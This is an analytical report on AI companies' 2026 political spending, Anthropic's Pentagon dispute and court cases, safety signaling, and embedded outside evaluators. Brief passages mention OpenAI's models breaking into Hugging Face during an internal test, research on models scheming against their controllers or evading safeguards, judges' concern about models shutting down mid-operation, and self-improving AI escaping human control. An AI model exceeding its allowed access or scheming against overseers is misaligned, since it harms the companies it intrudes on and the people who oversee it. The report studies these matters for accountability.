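The $180 million figure, from Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), counts contributions to political groups, and much of that money had not been spent on candidates. The center describes the contributions as an effort to elect candidates with favorable policies. If the total includes Anthropic's $40 million, that description is wrong for a large part of it, at least according to Anthropic's account of the restriction on its money. The total also combines contributions from companies and individuals,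 so it does not show how much any one developer gave.

Leading the Future raised $125 million and ended the campaign with just over $20 million. By Transformer's count, it spent at most about $28 million on candidates, which leaves about $77 million unaccounted for. Salaries, issue advertising and the nonprofit arm may explain some of that, but the use of Delaware corporations makes the rest harder to trace.

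### Did the money change any results?

By July, 25 of Leading the Future's 28 candidates had won their primaries and one, Jesse Jackson Jr., had lost. Public First had won every race it entered except Bores's. These records are weak evidence that the spending helped, because a group that backed 26 candidates who each had a 95 percent chance of winning would expect about 25 wins even if it spent nothing.

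The networks tended to back likely winners. White found that 105 of the 171 contests in which AI or crypto super PACs spent money were safe bets, and that the major networks backed no underdogs. According to Fox News, Leading the Future announced plans to support candidates in three reliably Republican districts, and two of the candidates already had Trump's endorsement. One of those two, Flint, lost in November. Some of Leading the Future's failures in competitive races therefore began as attempts to pick a winner.

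Campaign spending is most likely to affect the result of a crowded primary, where voters cannot rely on party labels and know little about the candidates. American Mission had spent about $747,000 on Gober's Texas primary by late February and paid for nearly half of all the advertising in his favor, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). He won the nomination, as did two other candidates the group supported in crowded Republican primaries. Some of them might have lost without the ads. But the industry also lost often in the Illinois primaries that March, so its spending was not a reliable way to win.

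Both networks largely stayed out of the races that would decide control of Congress. Shortly before the election, Sledge calculated that only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Campaign finance and industry observers told him that the groups had realized how unpopular AI had become. Another possible explanation is that a network can gain more by helping a future committee chair win easily than by joining an expensive fight it might lose.

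Colorado's 8th district is about the strongest evidence that Public First changed a result. You Can Push Back spent $977,000 to help Rutinel in the Democratic primary, and Public First's network then spent $600,000 against the Republican incumbent, Gabe Evans. Rutinel won both elections. But Democrats were taking similar seats across the country, often without AI money, so Rutinel would quite possibly have won anyway.

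There is no good evidence that AI money decided a general election. It might have decided the Bores primary, since the result was close, but nobody can say whether it helped or hurt him. Even where the spending didn't change who won, it could affect how members of Congress act, which election results can't measure. Candidates who won safe seats with an industry's help may feel indebted to it, and those who saw what happened to Bores may be less willing to back a safety bill.

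### Plans for 2028

In October, before the election, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The remark was awkward because OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had largely funded the super PAC network it concerned. But it did OpenAI little harm, since the company itself had not funded the network and the remark did not commit Brockman to stop.

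Leading the Future plans to continue despite its results in 2026, telling Politico that it was "committed to a multi-cycle effort" and that 2028 would show who actually cared. It has more than $20 million to start with. The obvious lesson of 2026 would be to spend more selectively in primaries, but the network has not said how it will change its approach.

Public First also intends to continue. "We showed our might," said Brad Carson. The group's harder problem is finding Republicans it can help elect. A safety movement allied only with Democrats would have little influence whenever Republicans controlled Congress.

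Leading the Future and Public First each help the other raise money, because donors to each fear the other. Guardrails Alliance could hurt both networks. If it makes AI money a political liability, candidates may not distinguish carefully between a check from a network linked to Anthropic and one from a network linked to OpenAI's president.

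## Anthropic, OpenAI and the Pentagon

In February 2026, the month Anthropic announced its first gift to Public First Action, the Defense Department labeled the company a risk to national security after it refused to let the military use Claude for two purposes. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department the same day. Anthropic then drew support from civil liberties groups, retired officers and some of its rivals' employees, while the department moved its classified work to other companies' models.

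### The two uses Anthropic refused

Anthropic was willing to work for the military. Intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Defense Department awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin set out the history in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic's terms for the department allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets on their own.

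In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that a promise to obey the law would not be enough, because AI made new kinds of surveillance possible that existing law did not address. He objected to autonomous weapons on the grounds that Claude was not yet reliable enough and a mistake might be grave. That objection could disappear as models improve, but the one about surveillance would last until Congress changed the law.

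The quarrel made the restrictions look stronger than they were in practice. They existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could neither enforce them technically nor see how the department used its model. The department objected mainly to a supplier having any say. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that operational control belonged to the president and the department, "not a tech company", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

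The department also had a more practical complaint. Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders had offered exceptions in December 2025, but only if officials called the company for permission in real time. If his account is right, it's easy to see why the military balked, since a commander wouldn't want to call a supplier in the middle of an operation.

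### The ultimatum

On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them. He said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would treat Claude as dangerous. Alternatively, he might treat Claude as essential and invoke the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply it without restrictions.

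Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on X and barred all military contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. He signed the formal determination on March 3. As of September 2026, Anthropic was the only American company ever to receive this designation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

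Michael made the department's case in a four-page memo, arguing that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation and that its conduct in the press had become increasingly hostile. But on March 4, the day after the determination, he emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The email makes it hard to believe he thought Anthropic would sabotage a military operation.

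### OpenAI's agreement

On February 28, OpenAI's *Our agreement with The Department of War* (2026) announced that the company had reached a deal the day before to deploy its AI in classified systems. OpenAI said it had asked the department to offer the same arrangement to all AI companies.

In January, Hegseth had ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract. In a memo to his staff, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguard, which he called a "safety layer", as "safety theater". If the department applied its rule and Amodei described the deal correctly, Anthropic wanted a contract that prohibited some lawful uses, while OpenAI relied at least partly on technical safeguards. Amodei's criticism of those safeguards carries little weight, since he had just lost the customer to OpenAI.

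A technical safeguard can be at least as strong as a contractual one, depending on what the software blocks and who can change it. A supplier that can't monitor compliance with a contract has to rely on the customer's honesty, whereas software can block a request.

OpenAI's request on behalf of its rivals made the deal look less like an attempt to profit from Anthropic's trouble. OpenAI also gave up very little by making it. If Anthropic had accepted the same terms, it would no longer have stood out for its restrictions, and OpenAI's version would have become the industry standard.

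### Two courts disagree

Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9.

| | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit appeals court |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Law behind the designation | A statute on sabotage of national security systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| First ruling | March 26: suspended the government's measures | April 8: left the designation in force |
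| Main ruling | August 27: for Anthropic on most claims | September 25: for the department, 2 to 1 |
| Latest status | Government's appeal of the March ruling still open in October | Anthropic's request for a rehearing still pending on November 20 |

Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it. By then the government had largely abandoned Michael's main argument, because the evidence showed that Anthropic could not access a model once the department was running it. Government lawyers also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other company's "black box" model. The government's remaining argument was that the department could not trust Anthropic, and Lin concluded that this distrust came mostly from the company's public statements.

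The appeals court majority saw no retaliation. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. That worry is about how a model behaves, not what its contract prohibits, so it might apply at least as well to OpenAI, depending on how the company's safety layer worked.

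Together, the rulings let the department keep Claude out of its own systems, including when contractors work on them. Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's broader boycott remain blocked. Lin never required the department to buy anything from Anthropic.

In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argues that the majority gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because the court has reversed rulings in favor of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Three cases are a weak basis for a forecast, but the panel may not be typical of the court. Trump appointed both judges in the majority, according to Bloomberg Government's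 *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

### Support from rivals

On the day Anthropic sued, employees of OpenAI and Google asked to file a brief supporting it on their own behalf, not their employers'. Several trade associations also supported Anthropic. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists TechNet, CCIA and the Chamber of Progress. All three had opposed state safety bills that Anthropic supported.

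Four of these associations, including TechNet and CCIA, told Lin that their members were struggling to decide what to do with products that contained Claude, and feared that the government could treat them the same way without any findings or process. The industry could therefore jointly oppose a government power that threatened all of it, even though it was divided over safety law.

Other supporters included retired military officers, 149 former judges, Catholic theologians, the American Civil Liberties Union and the libertarian Cato Institute. Only one brief on the appeals court's docket supported the department, and it came from a fellow at the America First Policy Institute. Anthropic's case appealed to a wide range of organized groups, though many probably cared more about the precedent than about the company. The briefs don't measure what the general public thought.

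By September, the department expected to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). It could choose from several other suppliers. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes records of the department's close relationships with OpenAI, Google and xAI.

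Google had ties to both sides and stood to gain something whether Anthropic won or lost. It rents computing power to Anthropic and sells AI to the Pentagon. Some of its employees and a trade association that lobbies for it supported Anthropic.

### What the refusal cost and what it gained

The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, less than 1 percent of the $16.3 billion in revenue that Anthropic later reported in its listing documents. Hegseth's boycott threatened much more of Anthropic's revenue. Anthropic told Lin that if the measures took full effect, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defense contractors and related customers, and that its total revenue for 2026 would fall by "multiple billions of dollars".

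Some of the damage was immediate. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it. One partner, which had been paying Anthropic millions of dollars a year, switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

Reuters reported in September that Anthropic said the designation had already cost it billions of dollars, but that loss is harder to verify. The figure in Lin's ruling was a forecast by Anthropic, which needed to show serious harm to win its case, and her March order suspended most of the measures within a month. It is also unclear what happened to the government contracts. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) quotes the appeals judges as writing in April that the department had canceled its contracts with Anthropic, but government lawyers later told Lin that Anthropic's federal contracts had not yet been terminated.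 The judges and the lawyers may have meant different contracts.

The same lawyers pointed out that Anthropic's valuation had risen since the dispute began. Lin replied that her injunction had prevented the worst harm. Both points can be true, but neither shows whether the refusal itself attracted customers.

The best sign that the refusal helped Anthropic is Ramp's count of business customers, in which Anthropic overtook OpenAI two months later. But businesses also choose a model for its quality and price, and many had reason to avoid a supplier that the government had blacklisted, so the count can't isolate the refusal's effect.

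Any consumer backlash against OpenAI was too small or too brief to keep ChatGPT from reaching a billion weekly users by August. People who cancel a chatbot subscription in protest can easily return. Consumers also mattered less to Anthropic, since it sold mostly to businesses. Support from rivals' employees may have helped Anthropic hire, though signing a brief is a much smaller step than changing jobs.

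The refusal did not ruin Anthropic, which had completed a record stock listing by November. The company was able to hold out alone partly because a judge had limited the punishment, a ruling it could not have counted on in February.

### Why Anthropic refused

The evidence that Anthropic refused on principle is fairly strong. It had prohibited both uses in its contracts with the department before anyone outside was paying attention. It also refused two days after Hegseth had told Amodei what would happen, and knowing that risk makes the refusal more credible. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department switch to another supplier, which would be odd if he were trying to gain control over military operations.

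Still, the principle was narrow. Anthropic accepted offensive cyber operations, and Amodei said it had never objected to a particular military operation. Michael's account of exceptions by telephone, if accurate, suggests that the two prohibitions were not absolute.

The argument that Anthropic refused in order to build its brand rests on how publicly it did so. While the private talks continued, Amodei published a long essay about the dangers of AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, discussed them with The New York Times, and then publicly announced his refusal. Michael accused the company of using the negotiations for public relations. But Hegseth was also criticizing Anthropic's position in the press, and Amodei had written about AI safety for years. If Anthropic had been concerned mainly with its image, refusing would have been a big risk, because its business customers were the ones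 most likely to worry about a government blacklist.

The two sides may also simply have failed to close a deal they could have made. They had exchanged drafts for three months, and on March 4 Michael thought they were close to agreement. That day, The Information published Amodei's memo to his staff, in which he accused OpenAI and the department of "straight up lies". The leak may well have ended the talks, though Lin's account of the emails does not show that it did. She thought the government would probably have made a quiet deal after punishing Anthropic in public. If so, the contract terms alone cannot explain the punishment.

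The draft attached to Michael's email would help distinguish between these explanations. If it kept both prohibitions intact, the department had nearly given in to Anthropic, but if it weakened them, Anthropic was closer to OpenAI's position than its public statements implied. The best evidence that the refusal was an investment in Anthropic's brand would be internal forecasts of how customers would react to it, and none have become public.

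From what is known, principle explains the company's refusal better than publicity does, because the restrictions came first and the threatened losses were large. Concern for its reputation may still have influenced how publicly the company refused.

### Relations with the government in late 2026

Anthropic kept the favor of parts of the government. In April 2026 it briefed senior officials on Mythos, a new model it was offering for cybersecurity, and Amodei had what the company called constructive talks at the White House. According to news reports that month, the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use the model. Agencies that wanted to protect their networks were evidently less concerned about the quarrel than Hegseth was.

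Relations between Anthropic and the administration improved only partly. The Commerce Department issued its export order in June, and Anthropic lost in the appeals court in September. Anthropic joined OpenAI in a White House accord that autumn, but its leaked draft bill suggests that it still did not trust the administration. OpenAI kept its Pentagon agreement. In late November, Anthropic was still waiting to learn whether the full appeals court would hear its case.

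## Safety as a brand

Anthropic and the Pentagon argued in public, so anyone could see what the company had refused and roughly what it might lose. Most safety claims by AI companies about themselves are much harder to check. A careless company can publish the same kind of policy as a careful one, so customers and voters need another way to tell them apart.

### Why outsiders struggle to check

A customer can find out in an afternoon whether Claude or ChatGPT writes better code. It is much harder to find out whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, or whether its developer would delay a profitable release after a bad test result. Catastrophes are rare, so a careless company may go years without causing one. Most victims would be strangers to the customer, so the customer has little reason to pay for an investigation. A voter has even less reason to investigate, since one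 vote hardly ever decides an election.

Specialists with inside information can struggle too. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, reviewed that part of the report using unpublished material and concluded that the evidence was inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about how people used the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but partly because of its own tests. An ordinary reader could not have known any of this from the original report.

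A company can also mislead people with an accurate statement. In a public report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

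### When an audit is convincing

A careful company can try to show that it is careful by sending a costly signal, one that a careless company would find too expensive to copy. The economist Michael Spence worked out the logic in 1973, using the example of job applicants who get a degree to show employers that they are capable.

Suppose that being believed is worth 50 to any AI company, in extra sales, easier hiring and goodwill from officials. A thorough outside audit costs a careful company 30, mostly in staff time and delays. It costs a careless company 70, because the auditors find problems that the company then has to fix or explain. The careful company gains 20 by accepting the audit and the careless one would lose 20, so only the careful one accepts. Customers can then trust the label without understanding the audit. In general, the signal works if

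cost to a careful company < value of being believed < cost to a careless company.

If lenient auditors cut the careless company's cost to 35, it gains 15 by accepting the audit. Both companies then carry the label, and customers can't tell from it which one is careless.

If there are many companies, customers may eventually notice that some of the audited ones are careless, and the label will lose value. Careless companies would keep joining until they made up 30 percent of the audited group, at which point the label would be worth only 35 (70 percent of 50). The careful companies would still pay 30 and gain only 5. They would therefore be better off with strict auditors that careless rivals would want to avoid, even if strictness raised their own costs to 40.

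An audit harms a careless company only to the extent that it makes bad findings public. If the company can choose a friendly auditor or remove the worst findings before publication, the harm falls toward what a careful company would face. Critics objected to the unlicensed evaluators in Anthropic's leaked draft bill because they feared companies would choose friendly ones.

### Advertising against ads

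In February 2026, a few weeks after OpenAI announced that it would test ads in ChatGPT, Anthropic ran Super Bowl commercials in which an actor playing a chatbot stops giving personal advice and starts promoting a product. The slogan was that ads were coming to AI, but not to Claude. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied on X that the commercials were funny but clearly dishonest, because OpenAI would never run ads that way. He also argued that ads would pay for free access, and that Anthropic sold an expensive product to rich people.

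Altman's objection to the commercials had some merit, since OpenAI had said it would keep ads separate from ChatGPT's answers. Anthropic's promise to keep ads out of Claude was still unusually easy to check, because any user can see whether Claude shows them. The promise would also be expensive for OpenAI to copy, because it has a huge free audience and an advertising business.

The promise therefore meets the condition for a costly signal, but it mostly shows how the two companies make their money. Anthropic gives up little by refusing ads because most of its revenue comes from businesses. The promise is useful to customers who worry that a chatbot might steer people toward a sponsor's products, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic would catch a dangerous model before releasing it.

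### The promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards to handle, whatever its rivals did. Anthropic removed that commitment in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping would not help anyone if competitors went ahead.

Kaplan's argument is reasonable, because a pause by the most cautious developer could leave the least cautious one in the lead. But Anthropic also had rivals in 2023, when it made the promise and benefited from the praise. A commitment to pause requires no sacrifice until a model nears the limit, so its value as a signal depends on people believing that the company will keep it at that point. Withdrawing this one made Anthropic's other voluntary promises less believable.

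Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said Anthropic was dropping the "veneer of safety" it had marketed itself with. She also thought the company had always focused its policies too much on future catastrophes and too little on ordinary harms from current chatbots, such as errors. This second criticism would apply even if Anthropic had kept every promise about pausing.

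In the same month, Anthropic risked a large part of its revenue to keep two restrictions on military use. Unlike the pause, those restrictions did not require it to fall behind its competitors in building models. It may be more willing to lose customers than to fall behind.

### Outsiders inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. He compared them to the supervisors governments place inside banks. OpenAI's Sam Altman made a matching pledge on September 12. Anthropic announced its terms with METR on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators*, and OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on November 16.

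OpenAI chose METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its four assessors. Apollo studies whether models scheme against the people who control them, and Transluce builds tools for examining how models behave. Goodfire is a company that studies the internal workings of models. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe what their teams will do.

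| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Staff and duration | Six METR staff, with no end date announced | Apollo: six people for four months. Transluce: a team for six weeks |
| Access | Similar to an employee's, including internal tools | Limited to an agreed scope |
| Who publishes | METR | Each assessor |
| What the company can change | It can require some redactions but has no veto | It can redact confidential information and request a delay |
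| What assessors can say about the limits | METR could disclose in its November report that Anthropic had redacted material, and whether the findings depended on it | Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work |

Anthropic's terms are more generous, at least for METR. Boero (2026) writes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the company cannot block METR's conclusions, but it can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's other evaluators, including the consulting firm Accenture and the biosecurity group SecureBio, get less access and narrower rights to publish.

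METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, interviewing employees and studying internal data on computing power, headcount and use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

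METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other AI developers move faster. That is a plausible safety reason, but a company would also want to keep the same information from competitors for purely commercial reasons. Liam Byrne, the chair of a UK parliamentary committee, asked about the redactions. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, refused on December 4 to give the committee the unredacted report, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

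Because METR has the right to disclose redactions, a company that hides a damaging finding cannot stop METR from telling the public that something important was removed. But readers cannot tell whether the missing evidence would embarrass the company or merely help its rivals. The conclusion that METR did publish was also unlikely to hurt Anthropic's business. Two weeks before the company's shares began trading, investors learned that its models were probably improving twice as fast as before.

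In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison with bank supervisors, arguing that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time, and that the two organizations are too close socially. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to decline an audit.

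METR's review of the February report is good evidence that METR will criticize Anthropic, but nobody knows how it would behave if a finding threatened to delay a major release. The argument about METR's authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic, unlike a bank dealing with its supervisor, can tell METR to leave, and only the prospect of bad publicity stops it.

OpenAI's arrangement is weak in a different way, because it is smaller than the one Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as apparently much more restrictive than the "employee level" access in his pledge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors and credits OpenAI for acting voluntarily. But he notes that the company presented the agreements as fulfilling its White House commitments,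 without mentioning Altman's pledge.

The assessors soon used their right to discuss the limits on their work. On December 4, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the project, which might leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect it. Even if the pilot ends without a clear answer, OpenAI will be able to say that it let independent assessors in.

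### Have rivals copied the substance?

OpenAI matched Anthropic's pledge within days, but delivered something narrower two months later. Still, OpenAI had let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4. In survey answers published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), it listed METR, Apollo and government institutes among those that had tested its o3 model before release. The November agreements go further, because Apollo can study how a model behaves during training and when OpenAI uses it internally. This access matters because OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test.

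Google and Meta, like Anthropic and OpenAI, gave evaluators access to their most capable internal models for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several months before Amodei and Altman made their pledges. Public rivalry between the two executives therefore cannot explain all of the industry's cooperation with METR.

The Future of Life Institute also publishes an outside expert panel's grades for companies' safety practices. In July 2025 Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-, and Meta and xAI a D each. In December OpenAI rose to a C+, matching Anthropic, while Meta and xAI stayed at D. Anthropic's July lead was over a weak field, because the panel gave no company more than a D for its plans to keep AI from threatening human survival.

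These grades can't fully separate what a company does from what it writes, because the panel relies on public documents and companies' own reports. A company may improve its grade by writing better policies without changing much else. The 2025 grades also predate Anthropic's change to its pause policy and all of the autumn agreements.

### Researchers who left

Employees can judge better than customers whether a company means what it says, so their departures can reveal something about the company. On September 9, 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic because AI might cause human extinction. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention in the following days, when the heads of AI companies also called for a slowdown. Altman's pledge came three days after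 Coxon's post.

According to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, Anthropic responded that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks. It cited its tests for dangerous capabilities and its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it had weakened in February. Coxon gave up his job, which makes his concern believable, but a person could also resign from the most careful AI company over extinction risk.

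OpenAI lost safety researchers in a more damaging way. On October 1 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three, later identified as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026) quotes the company's first statement, which said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that on October 9 OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

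The researchers gave a different account. Korbak said the company fired him over how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said that talking to METR was his job. In a joint letter, the three wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material with people at other companies. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

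These accounts are hard to judge between because OpenAI has not said what information the three shared. A company has to protect its secrets, and someone can break a sensible rule for a good reason. But the dismissals could hurt OpenAI's safety brand even if they were justified. Outside assessors learn a lot from talking to employees, and employees who think they could lose their jobs for it will be more guarded. In the signaling model, that would make an audit easier for a careless company to pass. The researchers also said in their letter that they feared OpenAI's handling of the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

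Six weeks later, METR agreed to work inside OpenAI, so the affair did not end their relationship. The November terms also include a section on discussions with employees. A useful test will be whether any assessor complains that staff are reluctant to talk.

### "Not a safe AI company"

On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety organized *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a public attack on the company's reputation. The statement accuses Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. It also accuses the company of weakening its safety pledges, lobbying for self-serving regulation, and using safety branding to win over investors, employees and the public. More than 1,000 people had signed by November 24, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott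 and Hendrycks, 2026).

Some of the charges are better supported than others. Anthropic did weaken its policy in February, but the claim that it did so "quietly" is doubtful, since Kaplan explained the change to a national magazine. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the center also accuses Anthropic of lobbying to weaken safety bills. Anthropic's 2024 requests in California and its leaked draft bill support that charge, but the company also endorsed laws in California and Illinois that most of the industry's trade groups opposed.

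The charge about racing is the most serious. The Center for AI Safety sees a disconnect between Anthropic's safety branding and its attempt to build AI that improves itself, and says the company presents that technology to investors as a core advantage. METR's findings support part of this, and White wrote that Anthropic broadly agrees with those findings. Anthropic's usual defense is that powerful AI is coming anyway and that careful companies should lead its development. If that is right, a company can consistently race to build AI while warning about its dangers. But almost any developer could use the same defense, and it would justify nearly any speed.

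Many of the signatories want opposite things. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, signed alongside leaders of groups that want to pause it. Tim Estes chairs Alliance for a Better Future, the pro-AI group allied with Leading the Future in the midterms. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, runs another AI company. Some signatories therefore had political or commercial reasons to hurt Anthropic. But that doesn't explain why many mathematicians and philosophers signed, or why Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre did, since they lead the institute that had graded Anthropic at or near the top in 2025.

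The statement's introduction says that Anthropic's rivals are racing too, but it singles out Anthropic for presenting itself as a safety company. None of the signatories were claiming that OpenAI is safer. Critics can hold a company to a standard it advertises, so Anthropic has more to lose than its rivals if someone catches it being careless. That risk is useful to everyone else because it makes the brand a little more informative.

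Two weeks later, Amodei published an essay proposing five principles for safety legislation. One was a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves, which White says would keep humans involved in AI development. This proposal addresses the main charge more directly than Anthropic's September defense of its safeguards did. But Congress has not passed such a limit, so it requires nothing of Anthropic, and if passed it would slow competitors too.

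### Do customers and voters notice?

Many people know too little about AI companies to compare their safety records. In early 2025, the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,123 American adults and found that a third had used ChatGPT, while a fifth had heard nothing about it. More people have surely heard of it since, but even those who know ChatGPT well may not know that OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about audits.

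The bank BNP Paribas estimated that Claude's daily users rose by 11 percent after Anthropic's Super Bowl campaign, a bigger increase than ChatGPT or Gemini had, although OpenAI and Google also bought commercials. But Anthropic's ads were about advertising, and an expensive, funny commercial can attract people who have no opinion on safety.

Anthropic overtook OpenAI in Ramp's count of business customers two months after it ran the ads, weakened its pause policy and refused the Pentagon. Customers may have been rewarding its caution, but they evidently did not punish it for dropping the promise to pause. They may also have had a different kind of safety in mind. A bank that buys Claude probably cares more about whether the model leaks its data or makes up figures than about whether Anthropic would stop training a dangerous successor.

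OpenAI's experience suggests that consumers forgive a lot. The company reported more than a billion weekly users in August, weeks after disclosing the Hugging Face break-in. The victim was another company, so the typical ChatGPT user lost nothing and had no particular reason to leave.

The signaling model depends on people being willing to pay more, or accept something worse, from a company they believe is careful. As long as Anthropic's models are among the best available, its sales cannot show whether customers would do that. A better test would be for Anthropic to delay a model over a safety concern while OpenAI released a stronger one. Customers who stayed would be accepting a weaker model for the sake of caution, but if customers left, every developer would have a reason not to delay.

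Investors have responded more clearly than customers have. The day after the Center for AI Safety published its statement, Anthropic raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Most of the investors had presumably decided to buy before the statement appeared, but the change to the pause policy had already been public for nine months.

Voters in November wanted tougher treatment of AI companies in general, and officials could learn little from their choices about which company voters preferred. An official who wants to please them can be hard on the whole industry. This makes a safety brand less useful politically, though Anthropic may still benefit if the officials who write the rules, and the experts who advise them, can tell the companies apart.

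## What rival companies ask for together

Anthropic and OpenAI advertised their differences to customers but asked Washington for many of the same things. In early 2025 the White House invited comments on its planned AI Action Plan, and the leading developers replied with long lists of requests. The companies wrote mainly to officials, about a year before the quarrels over super PACs and the Pentagon, so the lists are a useful guide to what they wanted when few voters were watching.

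### The requests of March 2025

The table compares five companies. The entries for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are based on the companies' own submissions (Anthropic, 2025; OpenAI; Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology*, 2025). The entries for Meta and Microsoft are based on press accounts, mainly PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want* and Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025), so a dash in their columns means only that these accounts mention no request.

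| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | Microsoft | Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Energy and permits | Faster permits, tax credits, loans | Faster permits, 50 gigawatts for AI by 2027 | Faster permits, less risk for energy investors | – | Faster permits, a modern grid | Four of five |
| Government purchasing | Faster approval, paid custom models | AI for most office work | Faster approval, several vendors | Open models where possible | AI in defense | All want more AI in government |
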